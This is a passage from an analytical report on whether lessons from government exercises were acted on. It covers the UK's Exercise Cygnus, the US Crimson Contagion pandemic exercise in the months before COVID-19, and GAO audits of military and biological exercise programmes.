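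In public and in private, the government described more progress than its own table showed. In May 2020 a health department official, advising ministers on whether to publish the exercise report, told them that there were "no major gaps" in carrying out the lessons and that the department had delivered the most important work in every area (Dodds, 2020, *Future handling of the report into Exercise Cygnus*). A month later, officials counted 14 lessons as unfinished. In November the government announced that it had accepted all 22 recommendations and that actions on all of them "have been taken forward", which was true in the sense that work on each had started.

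### Why the work stopped

The best-known explanation for why lessons from Cygnus went unimplemented is Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat paused everything except no-deal preparations and a few essential activities. The Independent reported that Hammond told the inquiry this had stopped parts of the programme that followed Cygnus. Officials in Scotland and Northern Ireland also put off pandemic work to prepare for no deal.

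Yellowhammer was an extreme case of a common practice. Roger Hargreaves, a senior Cabinet Office official, counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 for which the Cabinet Office had changed its priorities. Hammond said her staff had to set less urgent work aside whenever there were many emergencies at once. Preparing for a future pandemic is always less urgent than responding to a current flood, so it will tend to be set aside unless somebody prevents its staff from being reassigned.

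Hallett argues that the programme would have been late even without Yellowhammer, and the dates support her. Hammond had warned about the lack of resources in August 2017, and by April 2018 ministers had put back the completion date by a year. The secretariat's general pause came nine months after that. But the programme might still have finished before 2020 if the staff had stayed on it. Officials had drafted a community care strategy and sent it to the devolved governments and medical colleges for comment by February 2019, shortly before the work stopped. The government probably lost some of the year in which it could have caught up because of Yellowhammer.

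In the status table, officials attributed pauses to no-deal planning in only two of the 14 unfinished lessons, both about social care, and in the work on the concept of operations. They said communications planning had paused because staff were diverted to "ongoing response activities", which in June 2020 presumably meant COVID-19. For several other unfinished lessons, they gave no reason.

Ministers defended Yellowhammer as useful practice. Dowden said it had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic, because departments had learned to work together and the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Michael Gove, who was at the Cabinet Office when the pandemic began, called it some of the best preparation possible, according to The Independent's *Brexit planning helped UK prepare for Covid pandemic, Michael Gove tells inquiry*. Hancock said no-deal work was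 the only reason medicines did not run out (BBC News, 2023). Dunton (2023), in *DHSC perm sec admits ‘ready for flu, ready for anything’ shortcomings*, reports that Sir Chris Wormald, the health department's top civil servant, acknowledged that the work had diverted staff but also had benefits.

These ministers had an obvious interest in the argument, but it has some merit. Hallett accepts that Yellowhammer left the government with larger stocks of critical medicines and better knowledge of supply chains. The officials who compiled the table also credited it with better information from local forums and a greater ability to move staff between departments. These gains helped with only some of the problems that Cygnus had exposed. Extra civil servants can answer telephones and process data in a crisis, but in March 2020 they could not make up for the missing social care plan, which needed months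 of negotiation with councils and private providers.

Hallett's second cause is bureaucracy. She describes officials producing long documents and new processes when the country needed laboratories and contact tracers, and using jargon that hid how much was unfinished. This is mostly her interpretation, but health planning at ports provides evidence for it. In 2017 Public Health England found that no document explained how the many agencies at ports should work together on health, and it wrote a description of their roles. The health department did not agree to a programme of emergency plans, exercises and quarantine facilities at ports until November 2019, and none of this was complete when the pandemic arrived.

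The status table shows that the order of work after Cygnus was another bureaucratic problem. Officials could not finish the new national strategy until all the board's workstreams were complete. The concept of operations depended on the strategy, and guidance for care providers was tied to the same general update. In Wales, officials seem to have decided to wait for the UK board to revise the strategy. A delay in any one workstream therefore held up the documents that local responders most needed. The board could have issued interim guidance on each subject as it went along and corrected it later.

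Loss of institutional memory explains the longer history well. Few people working on Cygnus would have remembered Shipshape, and Public Health England warned that organisations were relying on fading memories of 2009. Witnesses described a "revolving door" of ministers, and Hunt and Lidington had both left their posts by July 2019. But memory loss explains much less about what happened after Cygnus, because the senior officials stayed. Wormald ran the health department from May 2016 until after the pandemic began. Hammond, who had identified the shortage of staff in writing, led the secretariat from August 2016 to August 2020.

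Hallett treats a lack of openness as only a possible cause. The government had not published the report, so many organisations with a stake in the results, including nurses' representatives and private care homes, could not learn from it, and few outsiders knew enough to complain about the delays. Mark Lloyd, who ran the Local Government Association, the councils' national body, testified that it did not hear about Exercise Alice until 2022. Knowing that quarantine might matter "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning", he said. Councils could at least have prepared for their part in quarantine, but it's harder to know whether outside pressure would have persuaded ministers to put more staff on the national programme.

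Of the four causes, the shortage of staff time has the strongest support, because it appears in letters and minutes written before the pandemic, when no one yet had to account for the response. In November 2019, for example, an internal email described the position of Northern Ireland's civil contingencies branch as "dire" and blamed years of underinvestment. The other causes help explain why so few people objected.

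### Would the UK have been far better prepared?

Hallett's claim covers much more than Cygnus. She concludes that the country would have been "far better prepared" for COVID-19 if the government had both run the system of regular, independently challenged exercises she recommends and properly implemented the lessons of past exercises.

Implementing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would not have been enough. The UK government's *Annex A* (2020) points out that the exercise was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways to prevent widespread transmission. The scenario began when the virus had already spread widely. A government that had implemented every lesson would have entered 2020 with the better plans it needed for care homes, overloaded hospitals, mortuaries and public messages, but still without a system for mass testing or contact tracing.

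Those subjects did come up in Shipshape and Alice, but on a small scale. Alice's scenario had 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. Duncan Selbie, who led Public Health England, testified that for the most dangerous infectious diseases, his agency had a few hundred cases in mind when it said "large scale". If officials had carried out Alice's action on testing, they would probably have planned for hundreds or thousands of tests, but COVID-19 soon required hundreds of thousands a day. Expanding a small system with the right contracts would still have been easier than building one from nothing.

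South Korea is the strongest evidence in Hallett's favour. After its MERS outbreak in 2015, it added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing fast. In January 2020 it quickly detected COVID-19 cases and isolated people who might be infectious. Wormald called its much greater capacity for containment "the key difference". But South Korea had learned from a real outbreak, in which it quarantined about 17,000 people. That experience may have persuaded politicians and the public to pay for preparations when an exercise report would not have.

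The ministers' three extra ideas from February 2017 may have been a bigger loss than any of the official lessons. Keeping people at home, planning for an unfamiliar disease and using radical measures to control transmission were the main questions of March 2020. Emma Reed, a health department official who worked on emergencies, told the inquiry that she was not aware of any conversations about a possible need to plan for self-isolation, closed borders or mass quarantine, according to a summary by NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts. Work on these questions might have gone unread, but it would have given ministers some options to debate before the emergency.

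It is therefore reasonable to believe that the UK would have been better prepared if it had acted on the exercises' findings. The claim that it would have been "far better" prepared assumes that officials would have turned small findings into a large system, which was not among the exercises' recommendations. A plan could also have worked around the severe staff shortages in social care and the lack of spare NHS capacity every winter, but it could not have fixed them. Hallett doesn't estimate how many lives or how much money the preparations would have saved.

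### The replacement of the 2011 strategy

Cygnus showed that the 2011 national influenza strategy referred to some organisations that no longer existed, and that readers had to consult at least eight other documents alongside it. Public Health England suggested a review in its July 2017 report, but in June 2020 the status table still listed the update as paused.

The replacement, the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), appeared on 25 March 2026, nearly nine and a half years after the exercise and six years after the first COVID-19 lockdown. It describes its predecessor as "outdated". Neglect explains only part of the delay. It made little sense to publish a new influenza strategy in the middle of a coronavirus pandemic, and the government then had good reason to wait for the inquiry's report in July 2024. The new strategy is also more ambitious than the one Cygnus called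 for. It covers pandemics in general, all four governments endorsed its principles, and it draws on early findings from Exercise Pegasus, a later national exercise.

Publication formally completes the lesson, but the improvements still have to be made. The government has given itself until 2030, 14 years after Cygnus, to make them in England.

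## Case record: Crimson Contagion and the five months before COVID-19

The British government had more than three years between Cygnus and COVID-19. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finished a large influenza exercise, Crimson Contagion, on 16 August 2019, and the first US cases of COVID-19 appeared in late January 2020. Five months was ample time for some fixes but too little for others, so this case helps distinguish neglect from lack of time.

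### The exercise

Swine flu in 2009 and later outbreaks of Ebola and Zika had led HHS to conclude that the government needed practice at emergencies not run by FEMA, the Department of Homeland Security agency that normally runs the federal response to disasters. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a series of four events. HHS staff held an internal tabletop exercise in January 2019, officials from Chicago, Illinois and the federal government held another in April, and federal agencies met the participating states at a seminar in May. The last event, a functional exercise on 13–16 August, involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations.

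In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9 bird flu and fly home with it. The first American case appears in Chicago. The government's stockpiled H7N9 vaccines do not match the strain and can serve only as a priming dose. The exercise starts 47 days after the first American case, when the virus is spreading fast. Forecasts in the scenario are that 110 million Americans will fall ill, 7.7 million will be hospitalized and 586,000 will die.

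### What the players found

The final report contains 33 findings in seven areas, and about a quarter of the findings are strengths. For example, when the National Security Council called a virtual meeting at short notice, 24 of the 29 invited agencies joined without serious technical trouble.

The first area was legal authority. A 2003 presidential directive put the secretary of homeland security in charge of domestic emergencies, while a 2016 directive allowed a different department, such as HHS, to lead. Some participants were unsure which applied. HHS also had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay them. FEMA can do both once the president declares an emergency or major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, but officials did not know whether they could use that law for a pandemic.

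Participants estimated that making vaccines alone would cost $6.2 billion. HHS had little in its emergency fund, and extra money from Congress could take two months or more to arrive, while other countries bought up the available masks and drugs. States asked whether they could redirect federal grants they already held. HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) agreed orally to a 30-day waiver but never put it in writing, so the states could not have spent the money.

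The exercise showed that neither of the two main federal pandemic plans explained how the government would work with HHS in the lead. Agencies in the exercise also told staff to work from home, then found that they had too few laptops and that their remote-access networks could carry only a limited number of users.

Confusion over roles hampered coordination between agencies. Officials did not know which national conference calls to join because the schedules listed times and titles, some of them acronyms, but included little information about each call's purpose or audience. Several states sent requests for information that nobody answered during the four days, even after the exercise's controllers intervened.

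HHS and FEMA also used separate computer systems that could not exchange data. Staff at one desk had to copy each request by hand from FEMA's system into the HHS one, wait for the answer and copy it back. Both agencies sent the National Security Council briefings that differed in some of their content, although officials had agreed at two earlier events that HHS would produce a single briefing.

The exercise showed that the United States could not make enough masks, needles and syringes, and that factories abroad would not be able to fill the gap. States had no standard form for requesting supplies, so they wrote their requests as essays, and officials struggled to work out what the states wanted. When nobody acknowledged a request, states sent it again, which added to the backlog. Three offices controlled different kinds of supplies and tracked them in different systems.

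Schools were the main difficulty in public messaging. The CDC recommended opening schools six weeks late, but many local authorities could decide for themselves, and people were confused when some schools closed and others did not. Chicago's health department estimated that closures would cost the city about $40 million a week. States were less willing to follow the CDC's advice until they knew that emergency funding was coming.

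The exercise itself caused some of this confusion. HHS acknowledges that by day 47 of a real pandemic, officials would most likely have settled the details of the calls, and that the CDC did not use all its normal information-sharing systems in the exercise. The findings about confusion are therefore weaker evidence than the shortage of factories, which did not depend on how the exercise was run.

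### From the October draft to the January report

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings*, the coordinating draft of October 2019 that later leaked, already described nearly all of these problems. It grouped its findings into six areas because HHS had not yet separated funding from legal authority. It made no formal recommendations, which HHS added for the final version in January 2020.

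In the draft, HHS blamed the confusion over who led on conflicting "statutory authorities." Its most useful correction in the final version was to blame conflicting executive branch policies instead. This is more accurate, since both directives came from presidents, and a president could have reconciled them without Congress.

During the exercise, three of the 12 states said they did not understand how the government would distribute vaccine and stockpiled supplies. Nearly all of them said so at the after-action meeting, which strengthened the finding. HHS softened another finding in the summary by changing "cannot" to "may not" in a statement about whether supply chains can meet demand, but the full text kept "cannot". The final report turned the draft's itemised $9.2 billion for vaccines, antivirals and other supplies into a proposal for a standing $10 billion fund.

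Most of the recommendations list a responsible agency, but none has a deadline, and many are only to "consider" something. Nearly four months after the exercise, HHS was still asking participants to agree on the fixes. Robert Kadlec, the HHS assistant secretary who directed the exercise, wrote in a covering letter dated 9 December that the department was "seeking workable solutions".

### What five months allowed

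| Finding | What the fix needed | Possible in five months? |
|---|---|---|
| Directives disagree about who leads | A new directive from the president | Yes, if the White House made it a priority |
| HHS cannot task or pay other departments | A law and money from Congress | Unlikely |
| Plans do not cover a response led by HHS | HHS and FEMA revise two plans | An interim version, yes |
| Officials do not know which calls to join | A schedule giving each call's purpose and audience | Yes, within days |
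| Computer systems cannot exchange data | Access and training for HHS staff, then shared software | Access yes, software probably not |
| States have no standard way to request supplies | HHS adopts a form that FEMA already uses | Yes |
| Too little domestic manufacturing | Money, factories and raw materials | No |
| School closures vary without explanation | The CDC and states agree on guidance and messages | Mostly |

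There is some evidence for these judgements. The UK Government's model for managing lessons allows six weeks to revise a faulty procedure. FEMA officials told GAO that they typically review plans of this kind every two or three years. Once COVID-19 arrived, however, agencies adapted the 2018 pandemic plan and issued the new version on 13 March 2020, about seven weeks after the first American cases. A quick revision was therefore possible, though not necessarily likely after an exercise, because an exercise report rarely focuses effort the way an emergency does.

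Money also came faster than HHS had feared. The White House asked Congress for emergency funds on 24 February 2020, and President Trump signed an $8.3 billion package 11 days later, on 6 March. The request itself had come a month after the first cases. A standing fund would have removed both delays.

### Neglect or lack of time?

The New York Times described the draft in March 2020 and presented the exercise as one of a series of unheeded warnings. A majority report from the Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC 2022) similarly concluded that officials and experts had warned about planning deficiencies for decades.

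HHS officials, by contrast, told GAO that they could not address the findings because they were busy responding to COVID-19, and FEMA officials said that the response began before they could put solutions in place. GAO's *COVID-19* (2020) first reported the HHS explanation, less than a year after the exercise.

The agencies are right about the factories and probably about the new law. Their explanation is much weaker for the procedural fixes. Work on COVID-19 explains why nobody wrote a request form in February, but not why nobody had written one in the autumn. HHS seems to have put off the fixes until the report was done, which is normal practice but used up nearly all the available time. The players knew by 16 August that the request process was failing, and HHS had described the problem in detail by October. HHS could have started on the form while it was still editing the report.

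Some units may have fixed small problems without telling anyone. GAO did not check individual corrective actions, so the officials' statements are the best evidence that little had changed, and the officials had no reason to understate their progress.

A charge of long neglect also requires that officials knew about a problem well before August 2019. For several findings they did:

- **Crisis standards of care**, the rules for treating patients when hospitals are overwhelmed. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, issued guidance in 2009 at HHS's request and more in 2012. In 2019 some jurisdictions still had no plan.
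- **Emergency money.** Congress had authorised a public health emergency fund in 1983 and had rarely put anything in it.
- **Information from states.** After a 2010 exercise on an anthrax attack, the Department of Homeland Security wrote that states and localities needed to know better what each federal agency would ask them for. Crimson Contagion produced much the same finding.
- **Coordination.** GAO had warned in 2018 that the response to a pandemic could be "fragmented", according to Good Morning America's *Government watchdog group warned of 'fragmented' response to a pandemic in 2018*. Chris Currie, a senior GAO official, told its reporters that action to close such gaps often "doesn't get taken and it isn't tracked".

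GAO's wider review of biological exercises and real outbreaks also found that coordination and information were the commonest weaknesses involving several agencies.

Other findings were newer. The plans that left out an HHS-led structure dated from January 2017 and January 2018, so that gap was at most two and a half years old. The confusion over calls arose partly because HHS and FEMA had changed the usual calls for the exercise. State officials also objected to a decision, made for the scenario, to halt seasonal flu vaccination without a clear explanation. These were ordinary early problems, and it would be unfair to count them as ignored warnings. The supply request process is harder to classify because HHS does not give its earlier history.

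### Who led in 2020

HHS led the federal response at first, as in the exercise. The adapted plan of 13 March 2020 included options for either HHS or FEMA to lead. On the same day, Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act, a step HHS had called unlikely in its report two months earlier. He needed no new law to do this, so the White House and its lawyers could have settled in advance the legal doubt that had occupied officials in August.

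FEMA took over the response on 18 March. Its officials later insisted, including in testimony to Congress, that they had not been in charge of the disorganised effort before then. BuzzFeed News' *FEMA Told Congress It Had “Very Little Knowledge” About The Coronavirus Response* drew on internal documents showing that the agency had been involved much earlier. On 3 February, a FEMA official had compared the virus to a hurricane forming off the coast of Africa. Both accounts can be true, since an agency can take part in a response without leading it, but such disputes are more likely when nobody has settled the roles.

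After the change, FEMA's administrator ran a joint coordination group with the HHS assistant secretary for preparedness and a representative of the CDC. This was close to the unified command HHS had recommended in January, which used FEMA's national and regional structures. The government in effect implemented the recommendation within about two months, but in the middle of the emergency and without rehearsing the new arrangement. The White House had meanwhile set up its own coronavirus task force above the agencies. The Associated Press (2022) reported that HHS played a secondary role to the White House under both Trump and Joe Biden.

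The exercise may still have helped. HHS and FEMA leaders met daily during it and found it useful to place staff in each other's operations centres. Homeland security officials later told GAO that sharing a centre during COVID-19 was an example of better coordination, but did not say whether the idea came from Crimson Contagion.

### How states asked for supplies

GAO reported in 2020 that demand for supplies quickly exceeded what the Strategic National Stockpile held. A working request process could not have prevented that shortage, but it would have let states learn sooner what they were going to get, so that they could ration what they had or buy elsewhere.

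GAO interviewed officials from ten states and six FEMA regions. Officials from eight of the states and five of the regions described poor coordination between emergency managers and health officials, particularly over supplies. Officials in one state said that federal announcements about shipments did not match what they received. Others complained that they could not find out what was in the stockpile.

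In September 2020, GAO recommended that HHS and FEMA find interim ways to help states track their requests. Players in the exercise had asked for much the same thing 13 months earlier, in August 2019. They wanted status updates and a single system that everyone could see. HHS and the Department of Homeland Security objected to GAO's draft recommendations on supplies, and GAO revised them. HHS pointed to the work it had already done to increase supply, which addressed the shortage but not the tracking problem.

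This is the clearest case in which an easy fix was available and the weakness returned. The harm from the confusion is harder to judge, because states would have been short of masks anyway.

### What the exercise did not test

HHS had never rehearsed bringing Americans home from abroad during a pandemic, either in Crimson Contagion or in its earlier exercises, yet this was among its first tasks in 2020. When the first flight from Wuhan reached its quarantine site, the HHS agencies there did not know which of them was in charge. Government Executive (2021) reported that officials blamed some of the confusion on a decision by the department's lawyers to redefine the operation, but none could explain how an evacuation differed from a repatriation. Kadlec's office also approved letting people who had tested positive travel with other passengers, against the CDC's advice.

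The broader finding about unclear roles within HHS did apply to those flights, though. The department might have handled them better, even without practice, if it had already settled who led what.

Crimson Contagion also skipped the early stage of the pandemic, as Cygnus had. Starting on day 47 put every part of the system under strain at once, but nobody practised the early decisions, which in January and February 2020 included how to test for a new virus and whom to quarantine.

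### What has happened since

In August 2021, two years after the exercise, officials were still revising both federal plans. They told GAO that the new Biological Incident Annex, the broader of the two plans, would include lessons from both Crimson Contagion and COVID-19. FEMA published a revised annex in 2023. HHS also accepted two GAO recommendations on bringing citizens home.

The question of leadership took longer to address. In January 2022, GAO added HHS's leadership and coordination of health emergencies to its high-risk list, which is meant to keep the attention of Congress and the executive branch. The Press Herald reported that GAO's concerns about the department spanned four presidencies, and HHS officials said the problems were long-standing and that the Biden administration had inherited them. That December, Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. The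 office can coordinate departments, but it does not give HHS the power to assign them tasks.

Congress funded the COVID-19 response through emergency laws, six of which gave HHS about $484 billion, according to RISE Health. It does not appear to have created the standing $10 billion fund, so HHS would probably have to ask for money again at the start of another severe pandemic. The British government published a list of what became of each finding from Cygnus, but HHS does not appear to have done the same for Crimson Contagion. As of 2026, outsiders can check whether a plan has been reissued, but not whether a state that asks for ventilators would now get an answer.

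## Government audits that counted exercise findings

Cygnus and Crimson Contagion became well known because a pandemic followed them, so they may not be typical of exercises in general. Audits of whole exercise programmes are less prone to this bias. In 1979 and 1985, GAO audited the joint military exercises that the Joint Chiefs of Staff oversaw, and in 2021 it audited exercises for biological emergencies. GAO counted some things that case records can't show, such as the share of findings that entered a tracking system, but it didn't count how many weaknesses had been fixed in either period.

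### Military exercises in 1979

GAO published *Improving the Effectiveness of Joint Military Exercises* in 1979, a year after Nifty Nugget, when the Pentagon was spending about $148 million a year on joint exercises. The auditors visited two of the commands that ran these exercises, the European Command and the Readiness Command, which was responsible for joint training of forces in the United States. Both had recorded plenty of lessons but had long struggled to act on them.

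Officers at the European Command had to go through volumes of reports by hand while they followed current exercises and planned later ones. The command's exercise division had received only the executive summary of the report on Reforger 77, a rehearsal for reinforcing American troops in Germany. Officials said they had no real need for the full reports except as general information. This makes some sense, since a division gains little from a report it doesn't have the staff to analyse.

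The Army's headquarters in Europe monitored about 68 exercises a year. In April 1978 Army inspectors recommended six extra posts for the division that did this work, and it was still waiting for them at the time of the audit. The headquarters was also building a computer system to store unresolved problems, but the officer in charge ranked it last among his four main priorities.

The auditors then compared three years of reports on Crested Cap, an exercise in which Air Force units flew to Europe as reinforcements. The same two problems appeared in 1976, 1977 and 1978. Units arrived without all their field and life-support gear, which strained the host base, and crews were not trained to load the munitions they were supposed to use. GAO suspected there were more repeats. The Air Force changed the main headings of its reports from year to year, so the same problem could appear under several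 names.

The Air Force could have dealt with both problems through packing lists and training courses, without a new law or another department's agreement, but both problems recurred. This fits a shortage of staff time better than a lack of authority, though training does cost money.

The Readiness Command had planned a better system. In April 1978 it set up a group to improve its exercises, and it later appointed managers for 13 subjects, from air defence to logistics. Each manager had to review the deficiencies in that subject, judge whether the proposed fixes were adequate and follow them up. If a fix in an important area looked doubtful, the manager had to make sure that a later exercise tested it. Few organisations in this history have planned for retests so explicitly. The auditors praised the design, but the command had only partly put the system in place when they saw it.

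### How the remedial action program sorted problems

After the 1979 audit, the director of the Joint Staff agreed that all commands should share one system for exercise lessons. The European Command proposed a design in which each command would store its own lessons in a standard format and the Joint Chiefs would keep an index. Technical evaluators judged it feasible and clearly superior to two alternatives. But in April 1981 the Joint Chiefs announced that they no longer planned to develop a central system, and encouraged each command to build its own. They adapted an existing database of exercise critiques into the remedial action program for their own use.

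According to GAO's 1985 audit, participants in an exercise forwarded the problems they thought the Joint Chiefs should track, and the Joint Chiefs' staff put each one in a category. Only problems in the first category entered the program. Participants in Proud Saber 83, the mobilisation exercise of November 1982, forwarded 567 problems.

| Category | Meaning | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
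| Remedial action | Needs action by the Joint Chiefs, the services, the joint commands, the defense secretary's office or other federal agencies | 125 | Staff merged them into 46 tracked items |
| Single agency action | One agency can deal with it | 119 | Left to that agency |
| Lesson learned | Adequate procedures exist, but people did not follow them | 96 | No further tracking |
| Noted | Valid, but needs no correction | 206 | No further tracking |
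| Dropped | A duplicate or an error | 21 | Removed |

The Joint Chiefs used "lesson learned" to mean that people had failed to follow a procedure and that the Joint Chiefs would not pursue the matter, which is almost the reverse of the term's usual meaning.

The program accepted 22% of the problems, but this figure understates its coverage because the total includes "noted" items, which the staff had judged to need no correction, and duplicates. Of the 340 problems that called for some response, the program tracked 37%. Individual agencies may have fixed many of the other 215, but the Joint Chiefs had no way to find out. Some agencies had no system of their own. The Marine Corps set one up only in May 1984, the Air Force expected to have one by mid-1985, and the Navy had none.

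Merging 125 problems into 46 items put nearly three in each, on average. This is sensible when several people have reported the same fault, but it also makes it possible to close an item before every problem in it is fixed. GAO does not report how many of the 46 items were resolved, so the Proud Saber figures cover only what was entered into the system.

Proud Saber was also one of the best-covered exercises. As of July 1983, the program contained problems from only 13 of the roughly 350 exercises held since 1978. This was partly because participants had to report problems only from exercises that the Joint Chiefs directed, and the regional commands sponsored most of the rest. But the Joint Chiefs directed 67 exercises in fiscal years 1980 to 1983 alone, so most of those were missing from the program too. The two headquarters exercises that the Joint Chiefs ran themselves each year got most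 of the attention.

### Bridges and mobilisation dates

An enemy who brought down a bridge over a shipping channel could trap vessels in port when the country needed them. Several exercises between 1978 and 1983, including Nifty Nugget, Proud Saber and at least two Reforgers, showed that the plans for guarding such bridges were inadequate. GAO also raised the problem in an August 1983 report on wartime ports. In March 1985 the government still had not decided who was responsible for guarding the bridges. The president had ordered a study of this and other disputes over security responsibilities, and it was under way.

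Guarding a bridge was difficult to arrange because the armed forces, a civilian agency or the local police could each plausibly expect someone else to do it, not because it required new technology. Each exercise that exposed the problem again added evidence that it existed, which nobody seems to have disputed, but did not settle who was responsible for fixing it.

The other case GAO followed in detail began during Proud Saber, when the Army noticed that federal agencies were working to different timetables. One was planning for a build-up of two years before mobilisation day, and another for only six months. A shortage that looked urgent to the second agency might not concern the first, so they could hardly coordinate their plans. The Army asked the Joint Chiefs to track the problem. The Joint Chiefs' staff classified it as a "lesson learned" and took no action to resolve it. The Army assumed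 that the Joint Chiefs were now responsible and left the problem out of its own remedial program.

The classification looks like a mistake. The Army had complained that there was no common mobilisation scenario, so it is unclear which adequate procedure the agencies had failed to follow. To fix the problem, someone only had to choose a timetable and tell every agency to use it. The Joint Chiefs could not give civilian departments that order, but the first category explicitly covered problems that needed action by other federal agencies. Although the Army raised the problem as it was supposed to, no one listed it for action.

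GAO also collected testimony about other recurring problems, which is harder to check. An official on the Joint Chiefs' staff said that three major problems in the 1983 landing on Grenada, including one in communications, had also occurred about two decades earlier in the American landing in the Dominican Republic. The Air Force's inspector general found in 1983 that some deficiencies recurred in consecutive exercises, and blamed poor analysis and a lack of authority to hold anyone accountable. In 1982 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, reported "at least fragmentary evidence" that the services did not take the time to read after-action reports.

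### The Pentagon's defence

The Pentagon replied that it had kept the program small on purpose. It argued that if the Joint Chiefs had tracked every deficiency from all 350 exercises, the list would have grown to more than 100,000 items, "effectively masking the major problems".

That number is probably too high. It implies an average of nearly 300 problems per exercise. The big headquarters exercises produced about 500 each, but many of the 350 exercises were far smaller. The figure also counts more than five years of findings as if nobody had resolved any of them. Still, the argument is sound, because a senior officer can ask about 46 items every few months but not about several thousand. GAO accepted that many problems did not need central follow-up.

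GAO had asked for a shared database of all major exercise results that any command could search, including results the Joint Chiefs were not pursuing. The Pentagon agreed. Starting in March 1985, it would put more of the lessons on the WWMCCS computer network, which had mismatched aircraft and loads in two exercises.

The defence is weakest on the mobilisation timetables. The Pentagon said it reserved the program for problems that limited the services' ability to fight together. Agencies were planning for mobilisations of different lengths, which would seem to be such a problem. A short list keeps attention on the major problems only if the people compiling it recognise them, and nobody checked whether they had rejected any items by mistake.

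### The system after 1985

Landry (1989), an Army major, rejected the Pentagon's argument altogether in his master's thesis at the Army's staff college, *The Joint Lessons Learned System and Interoperability*. He found no evidence that an overloaded system had caused any of the failures he examined in cooperation between the services. He also pointed out that a low-priority problem can move up the list when money or interest appears, but somebody has to rediscover a problem once the staff have removed it.

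GAO lists all three recommendations from its 1985 audit as implemented. For the one on exercise results, it cites a universal lessons-learned system that was due to be fully operational in late 1987. The wording suggests the auditors closed the recommendation before the system was fully working.

According to Landry, the Army's own centre for lessons learned, which had opened in 1985, wrote to Army headquarters in September 1987 about four unresolved problems in radio communications between the services. The services had no common operating instructions, followed different doctrines, used different procedures to verify who was calling, and had some incompatible equipment. The centre's staff said some of these problems had been known since Grenada. All four were still unresolved in late 1988. One officer said the problems "went into a black hole", and the staff had trouble even finding out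 which office was dealing with them.

Both accounts can be true, because the recommendation was for a system that would let the services account for, act on and share exercise results, and a database mainly helps with sharing. Officers in one command can use it to read about another command's radio problems, but someone still has to make the services buy radios that work together.

A finding from the Army's centre had to pass through several layers of Army command to reach the Joint Staff, and someone at each layer had to agree to sponsor it. Small losses of findings at each layer could add up, as in the invented example earlier, but Landry gives no figures. He also relied on interviews with the centre's staff, who were unlikely to be impartial about the offices that had rejected their proposals.

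His more basic explanation was that, until 1986, the Joint Chiefs lacked the power to make the services change anything the services wanted to keep. That year Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act, which strengthened the chairman, and the reorganised Joint Staff gained a directorate with its own centre for lessons learned. In June 1988 the directorate revised the remedial action program. It renamed "lessons learned" as "procedural items" and required the staff to name a contact for each. A steering group that included the services would meet every quarter, and an annual report would go to the services, the commands and other federal agencies. Under these rules, the Army would have been more likely to learn that nobody was working on the mobilisation timetables.

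Landry thought the new arrangements were promising but had so far brought little benefit. He finished his thesis a year after the revision, too early to see whether the steering group kept meeting or the services paid attention. When the Pentagon disbanded the Readiness Command, the new directorate kept one earlier success, the command's database of exercise problems, and made it part of the joint system. GAO had singled out the database in 1985 as fully automated.

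### Biological exercises, 2009–2019

GAO's audit of exercises for biological emergencies covered the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Agriculture. It identified 74 exercises from 2009 to 2019 in which at least one of the four had rehearsed with another federal department or agency. There were at least three every year, and 12 in both 2010 and 2014, so a lack of exercises was clearly not the main problem.

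The records were much patchier. GAO could obtain after-action reports or other detailed documents for only 42 of the 74.

| Scenario | Exercises | With detailed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack on people | 24 | 18 |
| Natural outbreak of influenza | 22 | 11 |
| Natural outbreak of another human disease | 13 | 4 |
| Animal or plant disease | 12 | 9 |
| Unknown | 3 | 0 |

In some cases the agency had never written a report. In others, officials could not find one, or said they had no authority to release it and could not work out who did. GAO does not say how common each reason was. GAO also requested the reports during the COVID-19 response, when officials had little time to search, so more reports may exist than GAO received.

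The records were thinnest for natural outbreaks of diseases other than influenza, a group that includes the coronaviruses. With only 13 exercises, this may be chance. Still, someone looking in 2020 for what had gone wrong in earlier exercises for that kind of outbreak might have found documents for fewer than one in three. GAO's Chris Currie told Federal News Network that comprehensive reviews take a lot of time and resources. When the report goes missing, that effort is wasted, except for what the participants remember.

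In 28 of the 42 cases, the surviving documents list the national preparedness capabilities the organisers were assessing, and 27 of those exercises covered operational coordination. None covered the integrity and security of supply chains. Only four exercises, plus one series on anthrax, covered logistics and supply chain management, although shortages of protective equipment and testing supplies were among the worst problems of 2020. Officials from one state told GAO that some local governments had been reluctant to take part in biological exercises because they thought it a waste of time to rehearse something that would never happen.

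### The 507 findings

For a closer look, the auditors chose 19 after-action reports, 11 on exercises and eight on the real outbreaks of swine flu, Ebola and Zika. The reports contained 507 findings. Of these, 225, or 44%, concerned the work of more than one federal agency. Seventy of the 225 were strengths, and the other 155 were areas for improvement:

- 54 concerned the coordination of operations and resources
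- 52 concerned the handling of information
- 22 concerned plans, exercises and capabilities
- 27 concerned other subjects, such as public messages and work with foreign governments

About two-thirds of the shared weaknesses involved coordination or information. Even a well-designed procedure for sending situation reports fails if other departments expect a different format.

GAO picked exercises with many federal participants because these were more likely to reveal problems between agencies. The sample was therefore not representative, and GAO did not present it as representative. The 44% is probably higher than the figure for all 74 exercises. The 155 may also include some problems more than once, since two reports can describe the same one.

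The more serious limit is that GAO did not check what happened to individual findings. These kinds of weaknesses appeared in reports throughout the decade, and the auditors treated this as a sign of long-standing problems. They may well be right, but "coordination" is a very broad heading. If agencies had fixed every coordination problem they found in 2010 and found new ones in 2015, the count would look much the same. Individual cases, such as the 2010 anthrax finding that recurred in Crimson Contagion, are better evidence that problems persisted.

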